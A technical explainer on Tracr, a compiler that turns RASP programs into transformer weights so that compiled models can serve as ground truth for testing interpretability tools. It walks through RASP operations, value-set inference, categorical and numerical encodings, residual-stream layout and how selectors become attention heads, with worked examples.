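# Tracr: compiling RASP programs into transformer weights

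## RASP programs and the transformer that runs them

Tracr is an open-source compiler that turns a short program written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) into the weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It calculates the weights from the program itself, without training data or gradient descent. RASP has only a few operations, which correspond to the parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the compiler in January 2023 and presented the paper, *Tracr* (2023), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

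Researchers built Tracr because interpretability tools are hard to test. These tools try to explain what a trained network computes, but training leaves no written record of the algorithm against which to check the explanation. For instance, researchers train a small model called a classifier probe to predict some feature of the input from one layer's activations. High accuracy suggests that the layer represents the feature, but such results are difficult to interpret. In a compiled model, researchers know beforehand which layer computes the feature and which dimensions hold it, so they can check whether the probe's result is correct.

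A trained network that somebody has already reverse-engineered by hand could also serve as ground truth, but reverse-engineering is slow and the answer may be incomplete. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, a proposed mechanism for learning from context, where later researchers had to amend the hypothesis even for small attention-only models. Compilation avoids this problem by starting from the algorithm. However, compiled models are less realistic because they are simpler and tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues treat success on them only as a minimum bar for a tool.

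Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP before Tracr existed, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They wanted a simple abstract model of transformers, comparable to finite automata for recurrent networks, which were the main sequence models before transformers. They used RASP programs to predict how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need for a task. They trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best of four runs passed 99.5% accuracy.

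However, a transformer large enough to run a RASP program may learn a different algorithm when trained on the same task, so a researcher cannot be sure which algorithm is inside it. On the task of reversing a sequence, one head of the trained transformer matched the RASP program closely, but another seemed to find the sequence's length differently. It concentrated on the last position, whereas the program gives equal weight to all positions. Weiss and colleagues could bring the transformer's attention patterns close to the program's by including the program's patterns in the training objective, but they left the derivation of concrete weights "beyond the scope of this work", and Tracr now performs that derivation.

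Researchers were still compiling models with Tracr in 2026. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, needed models with known algorithms to test a method for deciding whether two networks work the same way without first finding out what either of them does. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. They compiled the six with Tracr and trained 100 variants of each, with different architectures and more ordinary weights but the same algorithm. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between the two groups. A working method should produce this pattern, and they could check that it did only because they knew the programs. In November, Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*,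 compiled two different programs for a single rule about adjacent tokens to test whether his analysis could pick out the intermediate computations that the compiler had put there.

### The operations of RASP

Given an input of length n, a RASP program works only with sequences of length n and with n × n matrices of true and false. A variable that holds one value for each position is an *s-op*, short for sequence operation. Two s-ops come built in: `tokens` holds the input symbols and `indices` holds the position numbers, which start at 0. On the input "xacx":

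```
tokens  = [x, a, c, x]
indices = [0, 1, 2, 3]
```

Strictly, an s-op is a function from inputs to sequences, and these lists are its values on one input. The distinction matters because a compiler's output must be correct for every permitted input.

An *elementwise operation* computes a new value at each position from the values at that position. `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9], and `tokens == "x"` gives [1, 0, 0, 1], where 1 means true. Tracr calls an elementwise operation on one s-op a Map and one on two s-ops a SequenceMap. Multiplying the indicator [1, 0, 0, 1] by `indices` is a SequenceMap and gives [0, 0, 0, 3].

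To combine information from different positions, a program first needs a *selector*, a true-or-false matrix that marks which positions are relevant to which. The operation `select(keys, queries, predicate)` builds one from two s-ops k and q and a condition p on pairs of values:

```
S_ij = p(k_j, q_i)
```

Row i belongs to the query position, the place that receives information, and column j belongs to the key position, the place that may supply it. Every matrix below follows this convention. (The overview in Weiss and colleagues' paper contains a formula with the two indices the other way round, but their worked examples have queries as rows, as here.) The selector `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each position, all positions with the same symbol. On "xacx" it is

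```
1 0 0 1
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
1 0 0 1
```

This matrix is symmetric, so it would look the same with keys and queries exchanged. An example from Lindner and colleagues is more telling. On the input "abc", `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` marks the keys that are smaller than the query:

```
1 0 0      query value 1: only key 0 is smaller
0 0 0      query value 0: no key is smaller
1 1 0      query value 2: keys 0 and 1 are smaller
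```

The operation *aggregate* takes a selector and an s-op v and averages, for each query position, the values of v at the selected positions:

```
aggregate(S, v)_i = (sum over j of S_ij · v_j) / (sum over j of S_ij)
```

With the selector just shown and v = [10, 20, 30], aggregate returns [10, 0, 15]. The first row selects only the 10. The second row selects nothing, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and RASP returns a default value instead, here 0. The third row selects 10 and 20, which average to 15. When a row selects exactly one position, aggregate copies the value there, so it also works on symbols that can't be meaningfully averaged. For example, `aggregate(select(indices, 1, ==), tokens)` copies the symbol at position 1 to every position, turning "xacx" into "aaaa".

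*Selector width* counts the selected positions in each row. For the same-symbol selector above, it gives [2, 1, 1, 2], which is how often each symbol occurs in the input. For a selector that is true everywhere, it gives the sequence length at every position, [4, 4, 4, 4]. Weiss and colleagues provide `length` as a built-in, whereas a Tracr programmer builds it this way. DeepMind's README for the code uses `length` to reverse a sequence. The s-op `length - indices - 1` gives the opposite position, [3, 2, 1, 0] on our input. A selector matches it against `indices`, and aggregate fetches the symbols from the matching positions.

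These operations make up nearly the whole language. The "restricted access" in its name refers to their limits. A predicate compares one key value with one query value without using the rest of the sequence, and a program can't loop a number of times that depends on the input. A transformer has the same limits because its attention scores are pairwise and its number of layers is fixed. The original RASP also lets a program join selectors with "and" and "or", but Tracr drops this feature.

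### A three-line program

The running example for the compiler is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx" the first line gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second builds a selector in which each query position selects itself and everything before it:

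```
             key 0   key 1   key 2   key 3
query 0        1       0       0       0
query 1        1       1       0       0
query 2        1       1       1       0
query 3        1       1       1       1
```

The third line averages `is_x` over each row. Position 0 has one "x" in one token, position 1 has one in two, position 2 has one in three, and position 3 has two in four, so the output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

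Weiss and colleagues used the program to check whether a string ever closes more brackets than it has opened. At each position, they subtracted the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets. A negative result means that more brackets have been closed than opened, because both counts are divided by the same number of tokens.

### The parts of the transformer

A transformer represents an input of N tokens as an N × d matrix x, with one row for each position. Each layer computes a result from x and adds it to x, so x becomes x + layer(x). This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Following earlier work on transformer circuits, Lindner and colleagues treat it as a memory where a layer can store results for later layers to use.

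Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, whose outputs add up, and a single head computes

```
A       = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)
head(x) = A x W_OV
```

The product x W_QK xᵀ is an N × N matrix of scores. Its entry in row i and column j depends on the vector at query position i and the vector at key position j. Softmax then works on each row separately: it takes the exponential of every score and divides by the row's total,

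```
A_ij = exp(score_ij) / (sum over j' of exp(score_ij'))
```

so that the entries in a row are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and a head "attends" to the positions where they are large. Row i of the output is the weighted average of the vectors x_j W_OV. The matrix W_QK thus sets where a head attends, and W_OV sets what it copies from there and into which dimensions. Textbooks usually give a head four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. They combine as W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, and W_OV = W_V W_O. The two-matrix form suits a compiler because each matrix has one job.

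The other kind of layer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP:

```
MLP(x) = ReLU(x W_1) W_2
```

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The MLP processes each row of x separately, so it can compute new values at a position, but only attention can bring in information from other positions. Tracr's transformer omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors in most transformers.

Like a transformer, RASP separates computation within a position from the movement of information between positions, and its operations correspond to the transformer's parts as follows.

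| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | the input embeddings, which fill the residual stream at the start |
| any other s-op | a portion of the residual stream that a later layer fills |
| elementwise operation | an MLP |
| selector | the attention pattern A, through W_QK |
| aggregate | the weighted average and the copying, through W_OV |
| selector width | an attention head followed by an MLP |

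In `frac_prevs`, then, the line for `is_x` becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become one attention head.

Selectors match attention less exactly than the table suggests. A selector's entries are 0 or 1, but softmax never gives exactly 0, so Tracr makes the scores of selected positions much larger than the rest. In a row with w selected positions, each of them then gets a weight very close to 1/w. A row with no selected positions is a worse problem, because its softmax weights must still add up to 1. If all its scores are equally low, the head attends to every position equally, as if the selector had chosen them all. Tracr therefore requires a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every input, which a head can attend to when its selector picks nothing. The compiled version of `frac_prevs` receives five tokens for "xacx", and only the four outputs after the BOS position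 are used.

Language models normally use causal attention, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. RASP and, by default, Tracr let each position attend to the whole sequence, which is why `frac_prevs` needs the condition `<=` to exclude later positions. Tracr also has a flag to compile for causal attention. The condition is then unnecessary, but programs that need later positions, including the usual way of computing `length`, no longer work as intended.

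### From program to weights

To compile a program, the user supplies the vocabulary, the maximum sequence length and a symbol for the BOS token. Lindner and colleagues divide compilation into six steps. Tracr first traces the program into a graph with a node for each operation. Second, it infers a finite set of values that each s-op may take, which is possible because the vocabulary and sequence length are limited. Third, it translates each node separately into an attention head or an MLP. Fourth, it assigns these blocks to layers. Fifth, it stacks them into a complete model in Craft, an intermediate representation in which every dimension has a name. Finally, it writes out the numerical weight matrices and fits the transformer's depth and width to them. The resulting model uses Haiku, a neural-network library, and DeepMind offers it as a reference version that users can convert to whatever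 implementation they need.

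## From program to graph, and how each variable is stored

Tracr implements RASP as a Python library, so a RASP program is ordinary Python code. When Python runs the line `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, it creates an object that records the operation and the s-op it applies to. It doesn't compare any tokens, because there is no input yet. The object for `frac_prevs` likewise refers to `prevs` and `is_x`, and these refer to `indices` and `tokens`. The programmer passes only the last object to the compiler, which finds the rest of the program by following the references.

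### The expression graph

The compiler starts with a queue that contains only the output expression. It takes the first expression from the queue and adds a node for it unless the graph already has one with the same label. For each of the expression's inputs, it then draws an arrow from the input to the expression and puts the input at the end of the queue. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty. Expressions without inputs, such as `tokens`, are the sources of the graph, and the output is its sink.

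For `frac_prevs`, the compiler first finds the selector `prevs` and the s-op `is_x`. From `prevs` it reaches `indices`, and from `is_x` it reaches `tokens`. The finished graph has five nodes and four arrows:

```
tokens  →  is_x   →  frac_prevs
indices →  prevs  →  frac_prevs
```

`frac_prevs` is a single node with two incoming arrows; it appears twice here only because of the layout. The selector uses `indices` for both its keys and its queries, but one arrow is enough because arrows show only dependencies between expressions. The expression stored at the `prevs` node records both roles.

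The trace runs backwards from the output, so it never reaches code that the output doesn't depend on, and that code adds nothing to the compiled model. An s-op that several later operations use gets one node with several outgoing arrows, so the model computes it once.

After the trace, each node has an identifier and its RASP expression. The next compiler step, or pass, adds a value set, which lists the values the s-op may take, and an output basis, which lists the dimensions of the residual stream that will hold it. The pass after that adds a block, which is the attention head or MLP that computes the s-op. With the vocabulary {a, b, c, x} and a maximum length of five tokens, the nodes of `frac_prevs` end up as follows.

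| Node | Expression | Value set | Output basis | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | built-in s-op | a, b, c, x | four dimensions | none |
| `indices` | built-in s-op | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | five dimensions | none |
| `is_x` | Map on `tokens` | 0, 1 | one dimension | MLP |
| `prevs` | selector on `indices` | none | none | part of the head for `frac_prevs` |
| `frac_prevs` | aggregate of `is_x` over `prevs` | 0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | one dimension | attention head |

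The selector has no value set and no dimensions in the residual stream because its matrix exists only as the attention pattern inside a head.

### Value sets

The compiler needs to know an s-op's possible values before it can decide how many dimensions to give it. It visits the nodes in an order that puts every node after its inputs, and applies one rule to each s-op. In the code, with L for the maximum sequence length, the rules are:

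| S-op | Inferred value set |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | the vocabulary |
| `indices` | 0 to L − 1 |
| a constant | that constant |
| selector width | 0 to L |
| Map of f on s | f(v) for every v in the set of s |
| SequenceMap of f on s and t | f(u, v) for every u in the set of s and every v in the set of t |
| categorical aggregate of s | the set of s |
| numerical aggregate of s | v / w for every v in the set of s and every w from 1 to L |

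A selector can choose from 0 to L positions, so selector width has L + 1 possible values. A categorical aggregate copies a value from one position to another, so it has the same set of possible values as the s-op it copies. A numerical aggregate averages the values at w positions.

Every set is finite, because the sets of `tokens` and `indices` are finite and each rule turns finite sets into a finite set. But the compiled model works only within the chosen vocabulary and length. For example, a model compiled for five tokens has no dimension for a sixth position, and the code raises an error if the input is too long.

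Lindner and colleagues describe these rules as simple heuristics that find a superset of the values an s-op will take. Some of the inferred values may never occur, because the SequenceMap rule combines every value of one input with every value of the other, even if the two can't occur together. In one of the compiler's tests, the vocabulary is {0, 1}, and the program computes `tokens + 1` and adds the result to itself. The first step gives {1, 2}. The pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) then give {2, 3, 4}, which is the test's expected result. But both inputs of the addition are the same s-op, so the sum is always 2 or 4.

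The same effect occurs in a more useful program, one that reverses a sequence. It computes the opposite position as `length - indices - 1`. For a maximum length of five, the compiler assumes that `length` is between 0 and 5 and that `indices` is between 0 and 4, so it infers that the result ranges from −5 to 4. But an index is always smaller than the length, so the five negative values never occur. If the compiler stores this s-op with one dimension per value, five of the ten dimensions stay at zero on every input.

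The compiler could find the exact set by running the program on every possible input, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. With 50 symbols and ten positions, there are about 10^17 full-length inputs. The rules only loop over values or pairs of values at each node.

Values that never occur can also cause errors during compilation. For example, if a program computes `1 / length`, the division fails because the inferred set for `length` includes 0, although no non-empty input has length 0. The compiler logs a warning, assumes that this input will never occur, and leaves the result out of the set. The assumption is correct here, but it would be wrong for `1 / tokens` with 0 in the vocabulary, and the warning would be the only indication of the error.

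However, the set can be too small in one case, when the s-op is a numerical aggregate. The rule for these aggregates assumes that the s-op being averaged holds only 0s and 1s, and the compiler stops with an error if its set contains a number such as 2. From the set {0, 1} the rule produces 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the average of three such values can also be 2/3. On the input "xxac", `frac_prevs` is 2/3 at the third position, a value missing from its inferred set. So the code doesn't always produce the superset that Lindner and colleagues describe. This doesn't affect the result of `frac_prevs` itself, because the attention head calculates the average directly and doesn't look it up in a list. It can matter when a later elementwise operation takes the average as its input, because the compiler builds that operation's MLP around the listed values.

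### Categorical and numerical encodings

Tracr can store an s-op s in two ways. The value set of s is {v_1, ..., v_m}, and s_i is the value of s at position i.

- In the *categorical encoding*, s has m dimensions, one for each possible value. At position i, the dimension for the value s_i contains 1 and the other m − 1 dimensions contain 0. Such a vector is called one-hot.
- In the *numerical encoding*, s has one dimension, which contains the number s_i.

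If the maximum input length is five, `length` can be any integer from 0 to 5. For an input of four tokens, the categorical encoding at every position is [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0], and the numerical encoding is [4].

The two encodings treat zero differently. In the numerical encoding, an s-op with the value 0 looks the same as one that no layer has computed yet, since both leave a 0 in the dimension. In the categorical encoding, the value 0 has its own dimension, which contains 1 when the s-op is 0, so a vector of zeros represents no value. When an aggregate's selector picks nothing, the head writes only zeros, so a numerical aggregate returns 0 and a categorical one returns "None", Python's marker for a missing value.

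The original RASP has no encodings because it never has to place values in a residual stream. Tracr adds them as annotations. S-ops are categorical by default, and the programmer marks the ones that should be numerical. This choice is limited because many operations work with only one encoding.

Selectors need categorical keys and queries. With one-hot vectors, the matrix W_QK has a separate entry for each pair of query and key values, so it can represent any predicate. If the key were a single number k, the attention score for a given query position would be a linear function of k, with its highest value at one end of the range. A selector then couldn't pick only the key 1 from the keys 0, 1 and 2.

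Averages need the numerical encoding. In "xacx", the values of `is_x` at the first three positions are 1, 0 and 0. If `is_x` is numerical, the head averages its dimension to 1/3, the correct answer. If `is_x` were categorical, the head would average three one-hot vectors and write 2/3 into the dimension for the value 0 and 1/3 into the dimension for the value 1. The result is not the one-hot code for any value, so a later layer that expects such a code would process it incorrectly.

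Copying a symbol needs the categorical encoding, since "a" and "b" are not numbers. The head must then attend to a single value to avoid mixing symbols. An aggregate's output has the same encoding as its input, so a program switches encodings with a Map, which can take either encoding as input and produce either as output. In `frac_prevs`, the Map for `is_x` converts the categorical tokens to numbers, which the aggregate can then average.

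Tracr can compute a SequenceMap numerically if it is a weighted sum of two s-ops, as in the bracket program that subtracts one fraction from another. For any other operation on two s-ops, such as multiplying `is_x` by `indices`, both inputs and the output must be categorical.

Lindner and colleagues note that when a program could use either encoding, the categorical one generally takes more dimensions and often requires an extra step to decode. For example, with a maximum length of five, `frac_prevs` can take 11 values: 0, 1 and the nine fractions between them with a denominator of at most 5. A full categorical encoding would need 11 dimensions, and that number grows roughly with the square of the maximum length, while the numerical encoding always needs one.

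### Craft and its named dimensions

After choosing the encodings, the compiler describes the rest of the model in Craft, where it refers to dimensions by name instead of column number. Each dimension of a categorical s-op is named after the s-op and one of its values, as in `tokens:x` or `indices:3`. A numerical s-op has one dimension with a plain name, such as `is_x`.

A Craft vector space is a list of such named directions, and a vector has a number for each. To define a linear map, the compiler specifies what each input direction maps to, and Craft fills in the matrix row by row. The compiler can therefore build the block for `is_x` from just the names of the token dimensions and the output, before the width of the residual stream or the order of its dimensions is set.

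Tracr then fits the blocks together using two operations on spaces. A *projection* moves a vector from one space to another by matching the names of their directions. It drops any direction missing from the new space and fills any extra direction in the new space with zero. *Joining* two spaces gives a space with all the directions of both, including shared directions only once.

The MLP for `is_x` uses the four token dimensions and `is_x`. The attention head for `frac_prevs` uses the five index dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and two special dimensions, one for the BOS token and one for a constant. When the compiler joins the two blocks' spaces, `is_x` appears only once, so the MLP writes to the same dimension that the head later reads, and the blocks need no other connection. To run a block, Craft projects the residual stream onto the block's input space, computes the result and projects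 it back into the full stream, with zeros in all other dimensions.

These zeros matter because a transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of overwriting what is there. If two s-ops shared a dimension, the stream would contain the sum of their values, and later layers couldn't recover the separate values. Tracr avoids this by giving each s-op its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. DeepMind's documentation describes each subspace as a separate chunk of the residual stream vector, so the first node might write to the first five components, the second node to the next five, and so on. Each value a layer writes therefore stays unchanged until the end of the model, and any later layer can read it.

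Tracr also reserves each subspace in every layer. The residual stream has the same width throughout, and the compiler doesn't check when an s-op is no longer needed. Compilers for ordinary programming languages routinely reuse a variable's storage after its last use. In a residual stream, reuse would take extra work, because some layer would first have to clear the old value by writing its negative. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the inefficiency and expect that trained models store information more compactly and use the same dimensions for several features.

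The names also let anyone who prints the residual stream label each dimension and follow the program layer by layer. In a trained model, a single dimension rarely has such a clear meaning, so an interpretability tool that looks at one dimension at a time might do well only on compiled models. Lindner and colleagues warn researchers to make sure their tools don't exploit this, and suggest rotating the model's basis as a simple remedy. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match keeps the model's function the same and the variables orthogonal, but spreads each variable over many dimensions.

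### The size of the residual stream

The `frac_prevs` model in Lindner and colleagues' paper has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. The program's own variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, are numerical and take up one dimension each, and the other 12 dimensions hold the input.

Lindner and colleagues name six of the 12: `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos` and `one`. The remaining six can be inferred from the code. In its current version, the compiler adds two symbols to the user's vocabulary, one for BOS and one for padding, which fills up short inputs. If the model in the paper also has a padding dimension, five are left for `indices`, which means a maximum length of five tokens. (Without padding, the same total would give six indices.)

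The compiler adds the BOS and padding symbols only after it has inferred the value sets, so a Map on `tokens` never has to produce a result for them. This is convenient when the tokens are numbers and the Map does arithmetic. The symbols still get dimensions because the model must represent them in its input.

The dimension called `one` contains 1 at every position in every layer. It is there because a matrix multiplication can't add a constant, since a zero input always gives a zero output. With `one` in the stream, a layer can subtract 3 from a variable u by giving u the weight 1 and `one` the weight −3. MLPs use `one` this way instead of the bias terms of ordinary neural networks, and attention heads use it to set the score of the BOS token.

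Before the first layer runs, the residual stream for "xacx" looks like this, if the 12 input dimensions are the ones inferred above:

```
          tokens                 indices            is_  frac_
       a  b  c  x  bos pad    0  1  2  3  4    one   x   prevs
BOS    0  0  0  0   1   0     0  0  0  0  0     1    0     0
x      0  0  0  1   0   0     1  0  0  0  0     1    0     0
a      1  0  0  0   0   0     0  1  0  0  0     1    0     0
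c      0  0  1  0   0   0     0  0  1  0  0     1    0     0
x      0  0  0  1   0   0     0  0  0  1  0     1    0     0
```

The BOS position has no index, so the first real token still has index 0, as in the RASP program. The last two columns are empty until the MLP fills in `is_x` and the attention head fills in `frac_prevs`. The columns for "b", padding and index 4 contain only zeros because this input doesn't use them.

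For other programs the count works the same way. With a vocabulary of |V| symbols and a maximum length of L, a program that uses attention has a residual stream of width

```
D = (|V| + 2) + L + 1
    + (sizes of the value sets of all categorical s-ops)
    + (number of numerical s-ops)
    + (number of selector widths)
```

The first line covers the tokens with BOS and padding, the indices and `one`. The sums cover the s-ops that the program computes. The last term counts helper dimensions. In the code, each selector width also needs one of these, where its attention head writes an intermediate result for its MLP. For `frac_prevs`, the formula gives |V| + L + 5, which is 14 for four symbols and a length of five. Each additional symbol or position adds one dimension.

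The reverse program grows faster because its intermediate results are categorical. DeepMind's example compiles it for the vocabulary {1, 2, 3} and a maximum length of five. Suppose that the programmer writes the opposite position as a single SequenceMap of `length` and `indices`. The width is then 31:

| Part of the residual stream | Dimensions | In general |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, with BOS and padding | 5 | \|V\| + 2 |
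| `indices` | 5 | L |
| `one` | 1 | 1 |
| `length` | 6 | L + 1 |
| helper dimension for `length` | 1 | 1 |
| opposite position | 10 | 2L |
| reversed tokens | 3 | \|V\| |
| Total | 31 | 2\|V\| + 4L + 5 |

Each additional position now adds four dimensions. The program uses `length` only to work out the opposite position, but the six dimensions for `length` remain in the stream until the end. If the programmer subtracts the 1 in a separate step and the compiler gives that step its own node, the intermediate result adds another ten dimensions. Lindner and colleagues mention that Tracr combines some consecutive elementwise operations into one. When it does, the intermediate result takes up no dimensions.

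In both programs the width grows in proportion to the vocabulary and the length. It can grow faster when a SequenceMap has many different outputs. Adding two numbers between 0 and 9 gives only 19 possible sums from 100 pairs. But if a program stores each token together with the one before it, every pair is a distinct value, and the s-op needs |V|² dimensions, which is 16 for four symbols and a million for a thousand. Combining two such pairs into a group of four tokens takes |V|⁴ dimensions, or 256 for four symbols. The numerical encoding can't help here, since only weighted sums can use it.

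A wider stream also means larger weight matrices, because W_QK and W_OV, written out in full, are D × D. Doubling the width quadruples their size, although most of their entries are zero. The stream is mostly zeros too. When the reverse program has finished, an ordinary position contains seven nonzero numbers in 31 dimensions, one for each row above the total in the table. This sparsity leaves room for compression, and Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to fit the 14 dimensions of `frac_prevs` into six without hurting its performance.

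## Selectors and aggregates as attention heads

After the compiler assigns every s-op a place in the residual stream, it builds the blocks that write to those places. Each aggregate becomes one attention head. The compiler derives W_QK, which sets where the head attends, from the selector. It derives W_OV, which sets what the head copies, from the s-op that the aggregate averages. A selector exists only inside a head, so two aggregates that share a selector become two heads with the same W_QK.

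### Attention scores from a predicate

A program that marks the positions just after an "x" needs two lines besides the one for `is_x`:

```
before = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
prev_x = aggregate(before, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1] and `prev_x` is [0, 1, 0, 0], because only the second token follows an "x". The selector's keys are the indices, which run from 0 to 4 for a maximum length of five. The queries come from a Map that subtracts 1 from each index, so their value set runs from −1 to 3.

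To build W_QK, the compiler evaluates the predicate on every pair of a query value and a key value. It writes 1 where the predicate holds and 0 elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues call the result the *direct attention matrix*. For `before` it is

```
             key 0   key 1   key 2   key 3   key 4
query -1       0       0       0       0       0
query  0       1       0       0       0       0
query  1       0       1       0       0       0
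query  2       0       0       1       0       0
query  3       0       0       0       1       0
```

The rows and columns of the direct attention matrix stand for values, whereas those of a selector stand for positions. The compiler fixes this matrix once for all inputs. For example, if the vocabulary has four symbols, the direct attention matrix for `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, however long the input is.

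One-hot vectors turn this table of values into the right matrix of positions. Suppose that the query s-op can take the values u_1, u_2 and so on, that the key s-op can take the values v_1, v_2 and so on, and that M is the direct attention matrix, so that M_ab = p(v_b, u_a). If position i has the query value u_a, the part of its residual vector that stores the query is the one-hot vector e_a. If position j has the key value v_b, the part that stores the key is e_b. The score that position i gives to position j is then

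```
score_ij = e_a M e_bᵀ = M_ab = p(v_b, u_a) = p(k_j, q_i) = S_ij
```

Multiplying by e_a picks out row a of the matrix, and multiplying by e_bᵀ picks out column b of that row, so the score is the selector's entry. In the full D × D matrix, M occupies the rows for the query s-op and the columns for the key s-op. All other entries are zero, so the other variables in the stream don't affect the score.

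For the input "xacx", position 2 has query value 1 and position 1 has key value 1. Their score is the entry in row 1, column 1, which is 1, so position 2 selects the position before it.

The table can become large. For a selector on two s-ops with 100 possible values each, it has 10,000 entries, and the compiler calls the predicate once for each entry.

An attention head can also use intermediate scores to attend to some positions more than others. RASP cannot express this because its selectors are either true or false. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation of RASP because it narrows the range of algorithms a program can express. They point to an extension with numerical attention patterns that Weiss and colleagues discuss.

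### A default position for empty rows

Scores of 0 and 1 are too close together for softmax to give unselected positions a weight near 0. With two selected positions out of four, the weights are 0.37 for each selected position and 0.13 for each of the others, where RASP requires 1/2 and 0. Tracr therefore multiplies all scores by an *inverse temperature*, T⁻¹, which is 100 unless the caller of the attention code sets another value.

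Multiplying the scores doesn't help with empty rows, such as the first row of the table above. Position 0 has the query value −1, which matches no key, so all its scores are 0 and stay 0 when multiplied. Each of the four positions would get a weight of 1/4, and the head would average `is_x` to 1/2, where the program's answer is 0. Lowering the scores of unselected positions wouldn't help either, because every score in the row would drop by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between them.

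DeepMind's README mentions the option of accepting this and treating an empty row as a full one, but RASP programs would then no longer mean what their authors expect. Tracr instead directs the head to the BOS token by adding a second matrix to the direct attention matrix:

```
W_BOS = β · (unit vector for one)ᵀ · (unit vector for tokens:bos)
```

A column vector times a row vector gives a matrix of rank one. This one has a single nonzero entry, β, in the row for `one` and the column for `tokens:bos`. Every position contains 1 in the dimension `one`, and only the BOS position contains 1 in `tokens:bos`. The new term therefore adds β to the score of the BOS position, whatever the query is, and nothing to any other score. For an aggregate, β is 1/2. (For selector width, β is 1, so that the head always attends to BOS along with the selected positions.)

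A comment in the code proves that this works, assuming the BOS position contains only the 1s in `tokens:bos` and `one`. The direct attention matrix has only zeros in the rows and columns for those two dimensions, so it adds nothing to the score of BOS, which is exactly 1/2. At an ordinary position `tokens:bos` is 0, so the BOS term adds nothing and the score stays at 0 or 1. The highest score in a row is therefore 1 if the selector picks at least one position, and the 1/2 of BOS if it picks none. Multiplying the scores by a large T⁻¹ puts almost all the weight on the positions with the highest score.

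The selection excludes BOS even when the predicate is true for every pair of tokens, because the value sets don't include the BOS symbol and so the table has no row or column for it.

The assumption about the BOS position must hold for every head in every layer. Attention heads for aggregates preserve it. As a query, the BOS position has zeros in all the dimensions that the direct attention matrix reads, so it gives an attention score of 0 to every other position and 1/2 to itself. It therefore attends to itself and copies zeros. But the block for selector width writes to the BOS position and has to remove what it wrote.

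Any β strictly between 0 and 1 would give the right answer for a large enough T⁻¹, but 1/2 best balances two errors. In a row with selected positions, the unwanted weight on BOS is roughly proportional to exp(−(1 − β)T⁻¹). In an empty row, the unwanted weight on the other positions is roughly proportional to exp(−βT⁻¹). The two exponentials are equal at β = 1/2, and moving β in either direction makes one of them larger.

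Lindner and colleagues introduced the mandatory BOS token for practical reasons, but they note that trained transformers sometimes also attend to the first token by default.

### The finished matrix and its error

Putting the pieces together, Tracr computes

```
W_QK = T⁻¹ · (direct attention matrix + W_BOS),   T⁻¹ = 100
```

For an aggregate, every entry of W_QK is thus 0, 50 or 100. In the 14-dimensional `frac_prevs` model, with the maximum length of five inferred earlier, W_QK has 196 entries. Fifteen of them are 100, one for each pair of indices where the key is at most the query, and one is 50. On "xacx", this matrix produces the following scores, with queries as rows:

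```
           BOS     x     a     c     x
BOS         50     0     0     0     0
x           50   100     0     0     0
a           50   100   100     0     0
c           50   100   100   100     0
x           50   100   100   100   100
```

Below the first row and to the right of the first column is the selector `prevs`, multiplied by 100. The row for "a" has two selected positions, and softmax gives each of them the weight

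```
exp(100) / (2·exp(100) + exp(50) + 2·exp(0))  =  1 / (2 + exp(−50) + 2·exp(−100))
```

Since exp(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²² and exp(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³ below 1/2. The BOS token gets about 10⁻²², and the two unselected tokens get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ each.

`frac_prevs` has no empty rows apart from the one for BOS, but `prev_x` has one at position 0, where the scores are 50 for BOS and 0 for the four tokens. The weight on BOS is

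```
exp(50) / (exp(50) + 4·exp(0))  =  1 / (1 + 4·exp(−50))
```

or 1 minus about 8 × 10⁻²². Each of the four tokens gets about 2 × 10⁻²². In both kinds of row, the largest error has the size of exp(−50) rather than exp(−100), because the BOS score lies only 50 away from each of the other two.

A 32-bit floating-point number near 1/2 can't record an error this small, because neighbouring values are about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ apart. The computer therefore stores the weight as exactly 1/2. Even with a million tokens in an empty row, the total misplaced weight is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

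Smaller factors would give visibly wrong results. The next table shows the same calculation for three values of T⁻¹, with `frac_prevs` at the "a" and `prev_x` at the first "x" of the same input.

| T⁻¹ | Weight on each selected position in the row for "a" | Weight on BOS in that row | `frac_prevs` at "a" (correct value 0.5) | `prev_x` at the first "x" (correct value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.181 | 0.409 | 0.354 |
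| 10 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 10⁻²² | 0.500 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

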